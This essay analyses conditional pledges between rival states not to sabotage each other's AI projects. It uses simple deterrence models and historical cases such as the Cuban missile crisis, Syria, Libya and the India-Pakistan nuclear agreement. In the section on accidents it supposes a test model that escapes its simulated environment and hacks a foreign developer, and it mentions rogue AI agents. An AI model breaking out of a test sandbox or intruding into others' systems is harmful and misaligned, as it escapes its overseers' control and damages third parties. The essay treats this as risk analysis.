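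Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives rough odds for a case where the United States leads and China might sabotage its projects. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%.

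The numbers are one analyst's judgments, but the steps matter for a pledge. The first two imply a 42% chance of an attack that causes a serious delay, not far from the 50% in the table. The last step concerns how B responds. Delaney thinks China would provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, and that the United States would be more willing to slow down if China did too. On that reasoning, if A accepted the limits it wanted B to keep, A's threat would be easier to believe and B would have less reason to resist it.

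## Whether the pledge reduces the incentive to strike first

The bargain depends on A's restraint as well as B's compliance. A must repeatedly decide whether to keep its promise or attack B's projects while it still can. Even if B has kept every limit so far, A may fear that B will break them later, when nobody can stop it.

Four quantities matter to this choice. Let *p* now be the chance that B later breaks out, meaning that it abandons the limits and tries to build an AI that could dominate A. (In the formula for B's choice, *p* was the chance that A attacks a compliant B.) Let *d* be the chance that a later response would still stop B, *D* A's loss if B succeeds, and *C* the extra cost of attacking now. By waiting, A expects to lose *p* × (1 − *d*) × *D*, so attacking looks attractive when

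*p* × (1 − *d*) × *D* > *C*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *D* at 1,000 and *C* at 30.

| Case | *p* | *d* | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long warning | 5% | 80% | 10 | Wait |
| Short warning | 5% | 20% | 40 | Attack |
| Short warning, but limits that B has less reason to break | 3% | 20% | 24 | Wait |
| Long warning, but A distrusts B | 20% | 80% | 40 | Attack |

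B is equally likely to break out in the first two cases, which differ only in A's chance of stopping B later. That chance depends largely on warning time. With *p* at 5%, A does better by waiting if its chance of stopping B later is above 40%.

A's pledge alone does little to change this. It may lower *p* somewhat, because B has less reason to break out if it feels safe. It also adds to *C*, because A would lose its reputation and its access to B's sites if it broke the pledge. But in the second case those losses would have to exceed 10 to change A's decision, and they may seem small to a government that fears for its survival. The pledge removes A's reason to strike only if the limits make a breakout less likely or give A longer to respond. B can do the same calculation, and will trust the pledge less if the limits do neither.

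A 5% chance of a breakout may be optimistic. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* estimates a roughly 48% chance that its proposed agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. An agreement can collapse without either country dominating the other, so this isn't an estimate of *p*. But if *p* were that high, waiting would be the better choice only if A had more than about a 94% chance of stopping B later.

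The formula also assumes that an attack now would be certain to end the danger. If the attack had a 70% chance of doing so, it would reduce the expected loss of 40 in the second case by only 28, and A would do better to wait.

### Promises that a stronger state can break

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and a settlement could leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem: a declining state may attack because its rival can't credibly promise to honor today's settlement after growing stronger. Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his work to show that a shift in power can lead to war even when both states have complete information.

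Suppose A and B have to divide a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year. The winner of a war now would get both prizes. A would have a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A expects 110 from a war (60% of 200, minus 10), and B expects 70. Both would do better to split each year's prize 60 to 40, which would give A 120 and B 80.

Now suppose B will finish a powerful AI before next year, cutting A's chance of winning a later war to 10%. A would then expect to gain nothing by fighting (10% of 100, minus 10), so B could take all of next year's prize. Even if B gave A all of this year's 100, A would do better to fight now for an expected 110. B would sign the 60–40 split today, but A has no reason to think B would honor it next year.

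Limits on AI can solve this problem by reducing B's future strength. If a cap on B's training meant A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, A could count on at least 40 next year. B could then offer A 70 this year and 40 next year, a total of 110, which is what A expects from war. B would keep 90 over the two years, more than the 70 it expects from fighting.

B's commitment to the limits is also a promise about the future, but A can check whether B is keeping it while the two are still fairly equal. A could not test a promise to use an overwhelming advantage kindly until B already had that advantage. A therefore has good reason to ask for limits instead of assurances about how B will behave once it has won.

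A's promise not to sabotage B has the same weakness if A pulls ahead instead, because A might become strong enough to disrupt B's lawful projects without fearing retaliation. B therefore has reason to want limits on A's AI too, even though the promise depends on B's conduct.

### What the leading state could do to be believed

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, which other countries might attack because it leads in AI, could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The closest equivalent in a conditional pledge is a promise by B about how it would behave after a breakthrough. Many of the difficulties in making that promise convincing also apply to A's promise not to sabotage.

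A promise by the leading state faces two main difficulties. The power shift problem is that the state's present behavior may be weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and penalties that matter to it today might later seem trivial. The type shift problem is that its intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. An adversary could believe the current president's promise and still worry about what the next president would do.

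A state can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost. In an invented example, an aggressive leader would gain 500 by trampling its rivals.

In the basic version of the formal model, a public pledge reassures a rival only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain. For example, if breaking the pledge would mean losing 20 in reputation but gaining more than that, an aggressive leader would make the pledge to avoid an attack and break it later.

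Spending 100 immediately on a gesture instead would work no better, because the money is gone whether or not the leader behaves well, and an aggressive leader would still gain 500 later. An aggressive leader might even pay more willingly than a restrained one, since it has more to gain from avoiding an attack. Ongoing costs that the leader must pay however it behaves, such as maintaining a military base abroad, have the same drawback.

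Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that the leader can recover by behaving well. The leader might, for example, place AI chips worth 600 in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips, and the leader would lose more than it gained. But if powerful AI made the leader much richer, 600 might soon be a small sum to it, and it might also be able to take the chips back by force.

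The leader could also make it impossible for itself to attack first, for example by using weapons that can fire only after the other side has attacked. Rivals would need to confirm that the restriction worked, that nobody could trigger the weapon by faking an attack, and that the leader had no unrestricted weapons. Similar guarantees about AI systems would require developers to work out how to make an AI reliably refuse certain orders.

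But complete reassurance may not be necessary. Patell and Guest think restraint would be very hard to demonstrate to a rival that was certain the leader would gain an overwhelming advantage and misuse it. A real government would probably be unsure of both, and might also expect to catch up eventually. In the short-warning case above, A stops preferring an attack once *p* falls below 3.75%, so a modest change in its beliefs could be enough to remove that preference.

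Some of these methods suit A's promise better than the promise they were designed for. A deposit of chips has to be enormous to outweigh the gain from dominating the world, but A would presumably gain much less by sabotaging one lawful training run. It might therefore be enough for A to place a moderate number of chips in a third country and forfeit them if the agency found that A had sabotaged a compliant project. This would still require someone to prove who was responsible.

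Patell and Guest's proposals on covert action also apply to sabotage. Under US law, the president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert operation before it starts and within 48 hours of approving it. In some circumstances, the president can tell only eight leading members or report afterward. They warn that such exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely, and suggest narrowing them. If the United States were the pledging state, Congress could require full advance notice of any covert operation against a foreign AI project. China couldn't see the secret reports, but it would know that more people who might object would hear of an operation before it began.

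A later Congress could repeal such a law, and the law might also backfire. Patell and Guest point out that new rules for AI-derived weapons could lead other countries to think the United States expects to have such weapons soon. A pledge not to sabotage could similarly alarm B if B took it as a sign that A had just found a way to do serious damage.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined what might tempt a state to attack over artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They listed factors that affect the risk, applied them to three scenarios, and judged the chance of war to be low in absolute terms. A later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*,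 reached the same conclusion.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors in the RAND study, which correspond fairly closely to the formula. The expected shift in power affects both how much A could lose and how long it can wait. The effectiveness of an attack determines how much of that loss A could avoid, and the cost of attacking is *C*. The last factor is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because they expect war or because they expect the rival to make extreme demands once it is stronger. If A doesn't believe that B would use its power this way, it has much less to fear from a breakout.

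The RAND study finds the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. Clark notes that teaching officials how powerful AI might become could therefore make war more likely. It might also persuade them to negotiate limits. A conditional pledge would therefore be most useful to governments that have started to expect a decisive breakthrough but don't yet think it is so close that they have to act.

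The study also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state that already had AGI might have better tools for sabotage and less fear of retaliation. If A is ahead, it could use the limits to hold B back, then sabotage B's projects anyway once it had the technology to do so safely. The pledge would therefore also need to protect B's projects that keep to the limits after A develops AGI, when it would be hardest to enforce.

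Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI would change the military balance less than many people fear. He doubts that it could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a first strike or provide a perfect defense against nuclear weapons. An attacker couldn't test such a complicated operation in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements, offline computers and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, *D* is much smaller for a nuclear-armed state than it would be if B could conquer it.

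Karl Mueller explains in the same collection why this may not be enough. Leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so A might attack to prevent a disarming strike that B could never have carried out. An outside body could help by giving both governments the same assessment of what current AI can do for a military. That would probably be easier to arrange while neither government thinks it is losing. Mazarr reported that most accounts of Chinese official thinking found no expectation that China would soon face a profound strategic disadvantage, though a breakthrough could change that quickly.

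The contributors disagree about whether slowing AI down would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states don't know how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because competitors neglect safety and security. The limits in a conditional pledge would prolong the period that worries Kreps, but inspections would reduce the uncertainty. By Kreps's reasoning, limits without inspections could be worse than no limits.

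A pledge also has to overcome each state's incentive to sabotage the other regardless of what the other does. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models this as a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Suppose, for illustration, that each state gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do, and that if only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each state then gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 2 when they could have had 3. A pledge could change this if breaking it lowered a state's payoff by more than 1.

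In many versions of the game, repeated play helps the players cooperate because each can punish the other later. Root found that repetition made the AI version less stable, as did pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough. Repetition probably fails to help because a player who expects to win outright soon has little reason to fear later punishment. Cooperation became possible when the model included dangers that build up for both countries, such as accidents, misuse and the spread of the technology. This result favors limits on work that both governments consider dangerous over limits that mainly protect one country's lead.

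### When a breach finding becomes a deadline

A conditional promise can give B a reason to strike first that an unconditional one would not. Once B learns that a breach finding is likely, it knows roughly when its protection will end. In the original example, if the commission finds a breach, A may disable the offending run after 30 days' notice. The notice gives B time to correct the breach, but also time to strike first.

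Suppose B would lose 100 if A attacked first, and 40 if B struck A's forces first and A hit back with what it had left. B does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of an attack by A is above 40%. It might put that chance at 5% before the complaint and at 60% after a finding that permits an attack. A would expect B to reason this way and might attack before the 30 days are up.

B could also use the time to finish the forbidden run. Mazarr argues that if a state reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks, it could prevent the attack. He made this point against MAIM, but it applies to any threat with a known date.

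Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential*, that suggests how a government might behave under such pressure. In their "Two Moonshots" scenario, participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. A pledge depends on such procedures, because A has to ask for an inspection, wait for the result and give B a chance to reply.

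A could try to calm B during the 30 days, but B might misread the attempt. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a private US–China crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If A moved its bombers away from B's border, for instance, B might conclude that A was protecting them from retaliation.

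The pledge can make the deadline less frightening to B by limiting what happens when it arrives. If a finding leads only to a pause in the disputed run, an inspection and the loss of some benefits, B might put the chance of an attack at 15%, well below the point at which it would do better to strike first. A's promise not to use force would hold whatever the commission decided. Separating that promise from the one about other sabotage therefore has a further advantage, though it weakens A's threat.

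Making the response depend on what B does instead of on a date also helps. B could stop the process at any time by switching off the chips and admitting inspectors. A would still worry about being deceived, but neither state would face a day on which the other was free to attack.

### Hardening the data centers

In Mueller's classification, a state can prevent an attack by making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, or offering the attacker something better than attacking. A conditional pledge belongs mainly to the third category, while Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies more on the first.

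Frelinger and Mueller's strategy draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defenses against a rival's rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is for the country to avoid disaster however the race goes and to have as many options as possible afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

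Resilience is attractive because a state can build it without a treaty, inspectors or agreement on who decides whether a pledge has been breached. The RAND study of preventive attack recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Resilience would also help if a pledge failed or if the attacking state had never joined it.

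But building these defenses could temporarily make a preventive attack more tempting. For example, B might start moving its data centers underground in the long-warning case, where *p* is 5%, *D* is 1,000 and *C* is 30.

| Stage | Chance that an attack now works | Chance that a later response works | Loss that A avoids by attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 100% | 80% | 10 |
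| During construction | 100% | 30% | 35 |
| After construction | 50% | 30% | 17.5 |

A does better to wait than to attack both before B starts building underground and after B finishes. During construction, though, A can still destroy the sites and knows that it soon won't be able to, so an attack looks worthwhile. Building underground is slow, so this dangerous period would be long.

A might also read the construction as preparation to cheat. If it raised its estimate of *p* to 10%, an attack on the finished sites would avoid an expected loss of 35, and A would have reason to attack even with only a 50% chance of success. B may be building only because it fears A or a third country, but a tunnel looks much the same whether the data center it protects is lawful or not.

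The pledge could deal with some of this by listing the protection that B may add freely. Guards, backup power, better cybersecurity and defenses against drones would help against terrorists and accidents without doing much to stop a determined great power. B could announce larger works in advance and let A install monitoring equipment during construction. Chip locks that need both states' approval would matter more to A as its missiles became less useful.

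A would also have less to lose from a breakout by B if its power grid, hospitals and military networks could withstand AI-enabled attacks. If *D* fell from 1,000 to 600 in the short-warning case, A's expected loss from waiting would fall from 40 to 24, and A would no longer prefer to attack. A could make itself more resilient without B's cooperation, and B would have less reason to object than if A built a new missile base.

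Some of A's defenses would have the opposite effect. A missile shield that protected A from B's retaliation would reduce the harm A risked by attacking B, and *C* would fall. Measures that help A survive an attack are therefore more consistent with the pledge than measures that would let it attack safely.

### Accidents that look like attacks

The calculation can also change because of something neither government did. Suppose an American company is testing how well its newest model can break into computers. The testers tell the model that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet, and the model breaks into a Chinese AI developer's systems.

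If a private American company's AI model hacked into Chinese systems by accident, Beijing might well suspect American intelligence, because the logs would show an American model on American computers using a skilled hacker's techniques. If Washington had pledged not to sabotage Chinese projects, it would have to argue that the intrusion was the company's mistake.

If B traced a break-in to A, it would have to judge how likely it was that the break-in was deliberate. Suppose B thinks that in any year there is a 2% chance of deliberate sabotage by A and a 6% chance of an accidental break-in by one of A's companies. The chance that the break-in was deliberate is then 25%. An official who put the annual chance of deliberate sabotage at 12%, with the same 6% chance of an accident, would arrive at 67% from the same evidence.

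If one of B's models accidentally broke into A's military networks, A might raise *p* from 5% to 20%, believing that B was preparing to break out. The expected loss from waiting would then rise from 10 to 40 even with a long warning time, and A would have reason to attack although B had kept every limit.

In a second exercise in the same RAND series, participants simulated a meeting of senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The *Infinite Potential* report on this "Robot Insurgency" scenario found that identifying the attacker was a central need. The responses that participants considered for an attack by China, by terrorists or by an AI acting on its own were incompatible. For example, Washington might need Beijing's help in shutting down infected computers to stop a rogue AI, but would be unlikely to get it after accusing China of the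 attack.

Such confusion could become common. According to RAND (2026), damaging AI incidents may keep happening in a world that uses advanced AI widely. A pledge meant to last ten years would then have to survive many incidents, some of them during disputes about compliance.

The two states could agree to report any escape or break-in by an AI within a day of discovering it, and to give the victim the model's logs. They could also agree not to treat an incident as a breach while a joint investigation is under way, provided the state responsible has switched off the system. A state might abuse this by passing off deliberate sabotage as an accident, so the investigators would need to question the developers and examine the original test setup. Developers could make such incidents rarer by running dangerous tests on computers not connected to the internet.

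## Earlier promises not to attack that carried conditions

States have previously made their restraint depend on another state's conduct in disputes over missiles, nuclear programs and poison gas. In the four conditional cases here, the United States held back, sometimes with allies. An agreement between India and Pakistan shows how a promise with no such condition has fared.

### Cuba: a promise whose condition nobody met

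In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval quarantine on the island. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that his military specialists could leave if Washington promised not to invade. President Kennedy replied by letter on 27 October, proposing that the Soviet Union remove the weapons under United Nations observation and accept safeguards against their return. Once the UN checks were in place, the United States would lift the quarantine and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba." Khrushchev accepted the next day. The United States also secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey, according to a footnote in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

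Khrushchev had not consulted Fidel Castro before accepting the deal, and Castro refused to let the inspectors in. American forces inspected the departing Soviet ships at sea instead. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, said on 20 November that the number of missiles removed matched the number Moscow reported bringing in and was close to American estimates. In the intervening weeks, the two governments had argued about what counted as an offensive weapon, until Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his IL-28 bombers too.

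Kennedy lifted the quarantine that day but did not consider the bargain complete, because nobody had verified on the ground that the weapons were gone or set up lasting safeguards against their return. The United States would keep checking by its own means. He also added a condition that was not in his October letter, that Cuba must not be used "for the export of aggressive Communist purposes."

In December Khrushchev complained that he had removed the missiles and bombers ahead of schedule, while the American commitment was long-term and nobody could confirm its fulfillment in the same way. He wanted the commitment registered with the UN and kept after Kennedy left office. Kennedy answered that he still needed adequate assurances about the weapons and about Cuba's behavior. In January 1963 the two governments told the UN that they had not resolved every problem but that the Security Council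 no longer needed to discuss the matter. Thant (1963) acknowledged this in *Letter dated 8 January 1963 from the Secretary-General*. An internal American memo from 1970, published by the State Department, describes the outcome as an implicit understanding that was "never formally buttoned down."

The United States has not invaded Cuba since, but it kept working against Castro's government by other means. In June 1963, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), officials briefed the secretary of state on a covert program that included "autonomous operations" by groups based outside the United States, with every possible trace of American involvement concealed. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14* shows that the program had been running for several months by then. Senate investigators reported in 1975 that its intended sabotage targets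 included Cuban power plants, oil refineries and factories. None of this broke a promise not to invade. Similarly, if A promised only not to bomb B's data centers, it could corrupt B's training runs without breaking its promise.

### The test of 1970

In August 1970 a Soviet diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the Soviet government still considered the 1962 understanding to be in force and expected the United States to keep to it. Kissinger reaffirmed it three days later. As he described it, the Soviet Union would put no offensive or nuclear weapons on Cuban soil, and the United States would not use military force to change Cuba's government.

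The Soviet note had also complained that Cuban exiles were planning attacks from American territory. The day after it arrived, the FBI reported that exiles in Miami had hired two boats to sink a Soviet tanker. The United States sent a Coast Guard cutter to escort the tanker and searched for the boats by air and sea, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Nobody found the boats, and no attack took place. A would face a similar problem if private hackers on its territory decided to attack B's AI companies, and B might blame A if A did nothing to stop them.

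Within weeks, reconnaissance photographs showed what was probably a Soviet submarine base under construction at Cienfuegos Bay. Kissinger (1970), in *Recent Soviet Naval Activity in Cuba*, listed a submarine tender (a ship that supplies and repairs submarines), mooring buoys, barracks and a soccer field. Moscow could have argued that it was keeping to the wording Kissinger had just given it, because a submarine in a Cuban bay is not on Cuban soil.

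Kissinger did not want to argue over the terms of the understanding. When the Soviet ambassador asked whether the United States believed it had been violated, Kissinger called this a "legalistic question," said he did believe so, and insisted that there would be no Soviet base in Cuba whatever the wording was. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* records that he also told the ambassador Washington would treat the affair as a training exercise if the ships left. The tender left on 10 October.

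The ships could leave without Moscow admitting a breach, and Washington planned no big press campaign. This supports letting B correct a breach quietly. But because the settlement was private, other governments had no agreed interpretation of the rule, and later arguments about Soviet submarine visits repeated many of the same points.

### Whether the promise still holds

The understanding may soon face a harder test. Just Security describes the Trump administration as open about seeking regime change in Cuba. CBS News' *U.S. military lays groundwork for potential action around Cuba* describes an internal Army message that some units might be needed in 90 to 120 days. In October Trump told a rally that warships returning from the Iran war could stop in Cuba, according to Scripps News' *Trump at South Florida rally revives the idea of military intervention* (2026). In a radio interview on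 12 November he said he would "certainly consider" military action (Shabad, Shannon and Kenny, 2026, *Trump says he wants to ‘get Cuba done’*). The United States had not invaded by mid-November.

Kissinger told Moscow that the United States would not invade Cuba to replace its government. The Ron Paul Institute's *Will Trump Break JFK’s Agreement on Cuba?* (2026) argues that Russia has kept its side of the agreement, since it never put nuclear missiles back on the island. Washington could defend such an invasion by arguing that the UN never verified the missiles' removal, that Cuba's conduct broke the condition Kennedy added, or that the promise lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. Khrushchev had tried to rule out at least some of these arguments by asking for a registered document.

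Cuba is still the most encouraging of the conditional cases, because American restraint has lasted through more than six decades and many changes of president. It is harder to say how much the promise contributed. An invasion would have been bloody, and until 1991 it risked war with the Soviet Union. American aircraft could also watch the island closely, so Washington didn't depend on the inspections it had been refused.

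Those inspections might also have been a problem for the United States. At one meeting Kennedy said that the Soviets seemed to be offering inspection in Cuba in return for inspection in Florida, where the exiles were active. His national security adviser suggested discussing reciprocal inspections that Washington would not be ready to carry out while Castro was in power, according to the State Department's *Summary Record of the 26th Meeting of the Executive Committee*. In a mutual AI pledge, A would have to accept the same inspections in its own data centers that it demanded in B's.

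### The American nuclear assurance

The United States first made a general promise in 1978 not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had renounced them. The main exception was for a country that joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking the United States or its allies. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review replaced this exception with a test of compliance, under which the United States would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and were "in compliance with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations."

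This policy is close in form to a conditional pledge, since it names an act that A will not commit and limits that B must keep. Washington, rather than a neutral judge, decides who is in compliance. When the policy came out, officials made clear that it did not protect Iran or North Korea. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, said that for proliferators "all options are on the table."

The policy also does not say how serious a violation has to be to void the assurance. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. If the 2010 wording had been in force, a literal reader might have concluded that South Korea had lost the assurance. It is hard to imagine Washington treating an ally that way. A rival could not count on the same leniency unless the text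 distinguished minor breaches from serious ones.

Later administrations kept the condition. The 2018 review added that the United States might adjust the assurance if non-nuclear technologies became capable of strategic attacks, which could plausibly include AI-enabled cyberattacks. The 2022 review, the last formal one, repeated the promise without that exception. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to carry out a less formal "nuclear strategy review," according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The 2022 wording therefore appears to be the current published policy, though the new review could change it.

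The United States still describes Iran as a violator. At the 2026 NPT review conference, it argued that alleged non-compliance should bar Iran from holding office there, the peace organization WILPF (2026) reported. The conference ended without agreement, partly because the United States opposed language condemning its own and Israel's attacks on inspected Iranian nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. Those attacks used conventional weapons, which the assurance has never covered, even for states in full compliance.

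The United States has never broken the assurance, since no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but the assurance probably explains little of that restraint. American presidents have had strong reasons not to use nuclear weapons against anyone, including states outside the assurance. Many non-nuclear states have found the assurance too weak and have asked for a binding treaty. The United States has ratified only one regional treaty protocol of this kind, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean.

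Sabotage is more tempting than nuclear war. If A alone judged B's compliance, A's good record on the nuclear assurance would give B little evidence that A could resist secretly spoiling a training run.

### Syria: a threat set aside

In August 2012 President Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to strike the Syrian government. Obama then asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. On 9 September 2013 his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea the same day.

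Five days later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove or destroy the weapons by mid-2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), would check the work. Obama never issued a formal promise not to attack. He put the strikes aside but kept his forces in position, so Assad had to infer that disarming would keep him safe from an American attack over chemical weapons.

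The UN Security Council said in Resolution 2118 that it would "impose measures" if Syria failed to comply. Any such measures would need another vote, which Russia could veto.

The first part of the bargain went fairly well. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and the last of it left the country in June 2014, during a civil war. But inspectors could never close the gaps in the declaration. Syria could also keep chlorine, which has ordinary uses such as purifying water, although the convention bans its use as a weapon.

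Investigators appointed by the UN and the OPCW reported in 2016 that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, so the finding of a breach brought no consequence, an outcome Resolution 2118 had left possible.

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later President Trump ordered a strike of 59 cruise missiles on the air base that American intelligence said the attack had come from. UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government in October, more than six months after the strike. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate the following month.

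The next year, the strikes came even longer before the investigators' findings. After an attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites within a week, on the day OPCW inspectors were arriving in Damascus. The OPCW's investigators concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma, killing 43 people. Syria and Russia denied responsibility throughout.

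The later findings support the attackers' judgment about who was to blame, but they came too late to restrain anyone. They also don't show that the strikes were lawful, since the Security Council had authorized neither. Measuring an AI training run might be quicker than investigating a bombed town in a war zone, but only if the instruments were already in place.

The case also shows that a declaration can be accurate but incomplete, and so leave a danger in place. The removal of 1,300 tonnes probably achieved more than a few days of bombing would have. But after Assad's fall in December 2024, the OPCW said that Syria might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites beyond the couple of dozen his government had declared.

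### Libya: what the promise covered

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. President George W. Bush said that Libya could regain "a secure and respected place among the nations" and that leaders who gave up such weapons would have an open path to better relations.

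American, British and international inspectors verified the dismantling, and Libya received much of what it had been offered. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, who used troops and aircraft against them. On 17 March the Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, with ten votes in favor and five abstentions. The United States, Britain and France began bombing two days later, and NATO soon took command of the campaign. In April the three countries' leaders wrote that it was impossible to imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. Rebels captured and killed him in October.

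Whether anyone broke a promise depends on what Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had offered, and neither had publicly promised never to intervene. Western officials could say that the 2003 deal concerned weapons and terrorism and did not permit Gaddafi to attack his own people. The Security Council had also approved the use of force for a reason unrelated to Libya's old weapons programs.

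But a ruler who gives up weapons presumably expects to be safer afterward, and Bush had used the word "secure." Russia and China, which had let the resolution pass, complained that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into a campaign to remove the government. The promise was intact on a narrow reading, but it had failed in the sense that probably mattered most to Gaddafi.

Gaddafi had not fully kept his commitments either. Libya's new authorities found artillery shells filled with mustard agent that his government had never declared, and OPCW inspectors confirmed this in early 2012. The United States and its allies could not have used that breach to justify intervening in March 2011, because they didn't know about it.

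Within days of the first bombs, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had persuaded Libya to disarm by promising security and better relations, and had then attacked it. The ministry called this a serious lesson. In 2018, when Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea's disarmament, Pyongyang reacted angrily and mentioned Gaddafi's fate.

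These statements are weak evidence of what caused North Korean policy, since the country had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 and its government wanted reasons to keep them. They are better evidence that other states watch how such bargains end, and that a legal distinction between a weapons dispute and a humanitarian intervention may not persuade them.

Keeping the nuclear program might not have saved Gaddafi. Much of Libya's enrichment equipment was still in crates in 2003, and the country was probably years from a bomb. An AI pledge would still have the same problem of scope if A and B later fought over something else. B could reasonably ask for a clause protecting its compliant projects in any dispute, but A would find it hard to honor that clause in a war if B's army used the same data centers.

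### India and Pakistan: a list and no condition

In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The two countries' prime ministers, Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, oversaw the signing of an agreement on 31 December 1988 that took effect in 1991. Under it, each country promises not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action, direct or indirect, aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. The wording seems broad enough to cover covert sabotage as well as bombing.

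Every 1 January the two governments exchange the latitude and longitude of the protected sites. The agreement doesn't limit what either may do at those sites, so neither has to inspect the other or find it in breach to know whether the promise applies. After the first exchange, in 1992, each government reportedly believed the other had left out an enrichment plant. The agreement has no procedure for settling such complaints, but these complaints did not release either side from its promise.

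The promise survived nuclear tests by both countries in 1998 and a border war the next year. More serious fighting began on 7 May 2025, when India launched missile and air strikes on Pakistan after militants had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Over four days the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery, and India hit several Pakistani air bases.

Rumors spread that India had struck Kirana Hills, which is near one of those bases and which many people associate with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A senior Indian air force officer denied it, and the IAEA said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. No good evidence has emerged that either side attacked a listed site. Even so, the rumors show that strikes near a protected site can look like a breach.

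India had suspended its part in a 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers before the fighting began, and Pakistan had threatened to suspend the 1972 agreement that underlies much of their relationship. The two countries still exchanged their lists of nuclear sites as usual on 1 January 2026.

Some of this success comes from the two countries' circumstances rather than the agreement's wording. Both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on a reactor could spread radiation across the border. Attacking a data center wouldn't carry that risk, so A would have one less reason to hold back. But the agreement's record suggests that rivals can exchange lists of protected sites for decades without the lists leading to attacks. An AI pledge could include a similar list of ordinary data centers, with a promise not to use force against them whether or not B keeps to the development limits.

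### What five cases can show

| Case | Act held back | Condition | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Invasion | Missiles removed and kept out under UN checks; later, Cuban good conduct | Washington in practice | No invasion by mid-November 2026; covert attacks continued at first |
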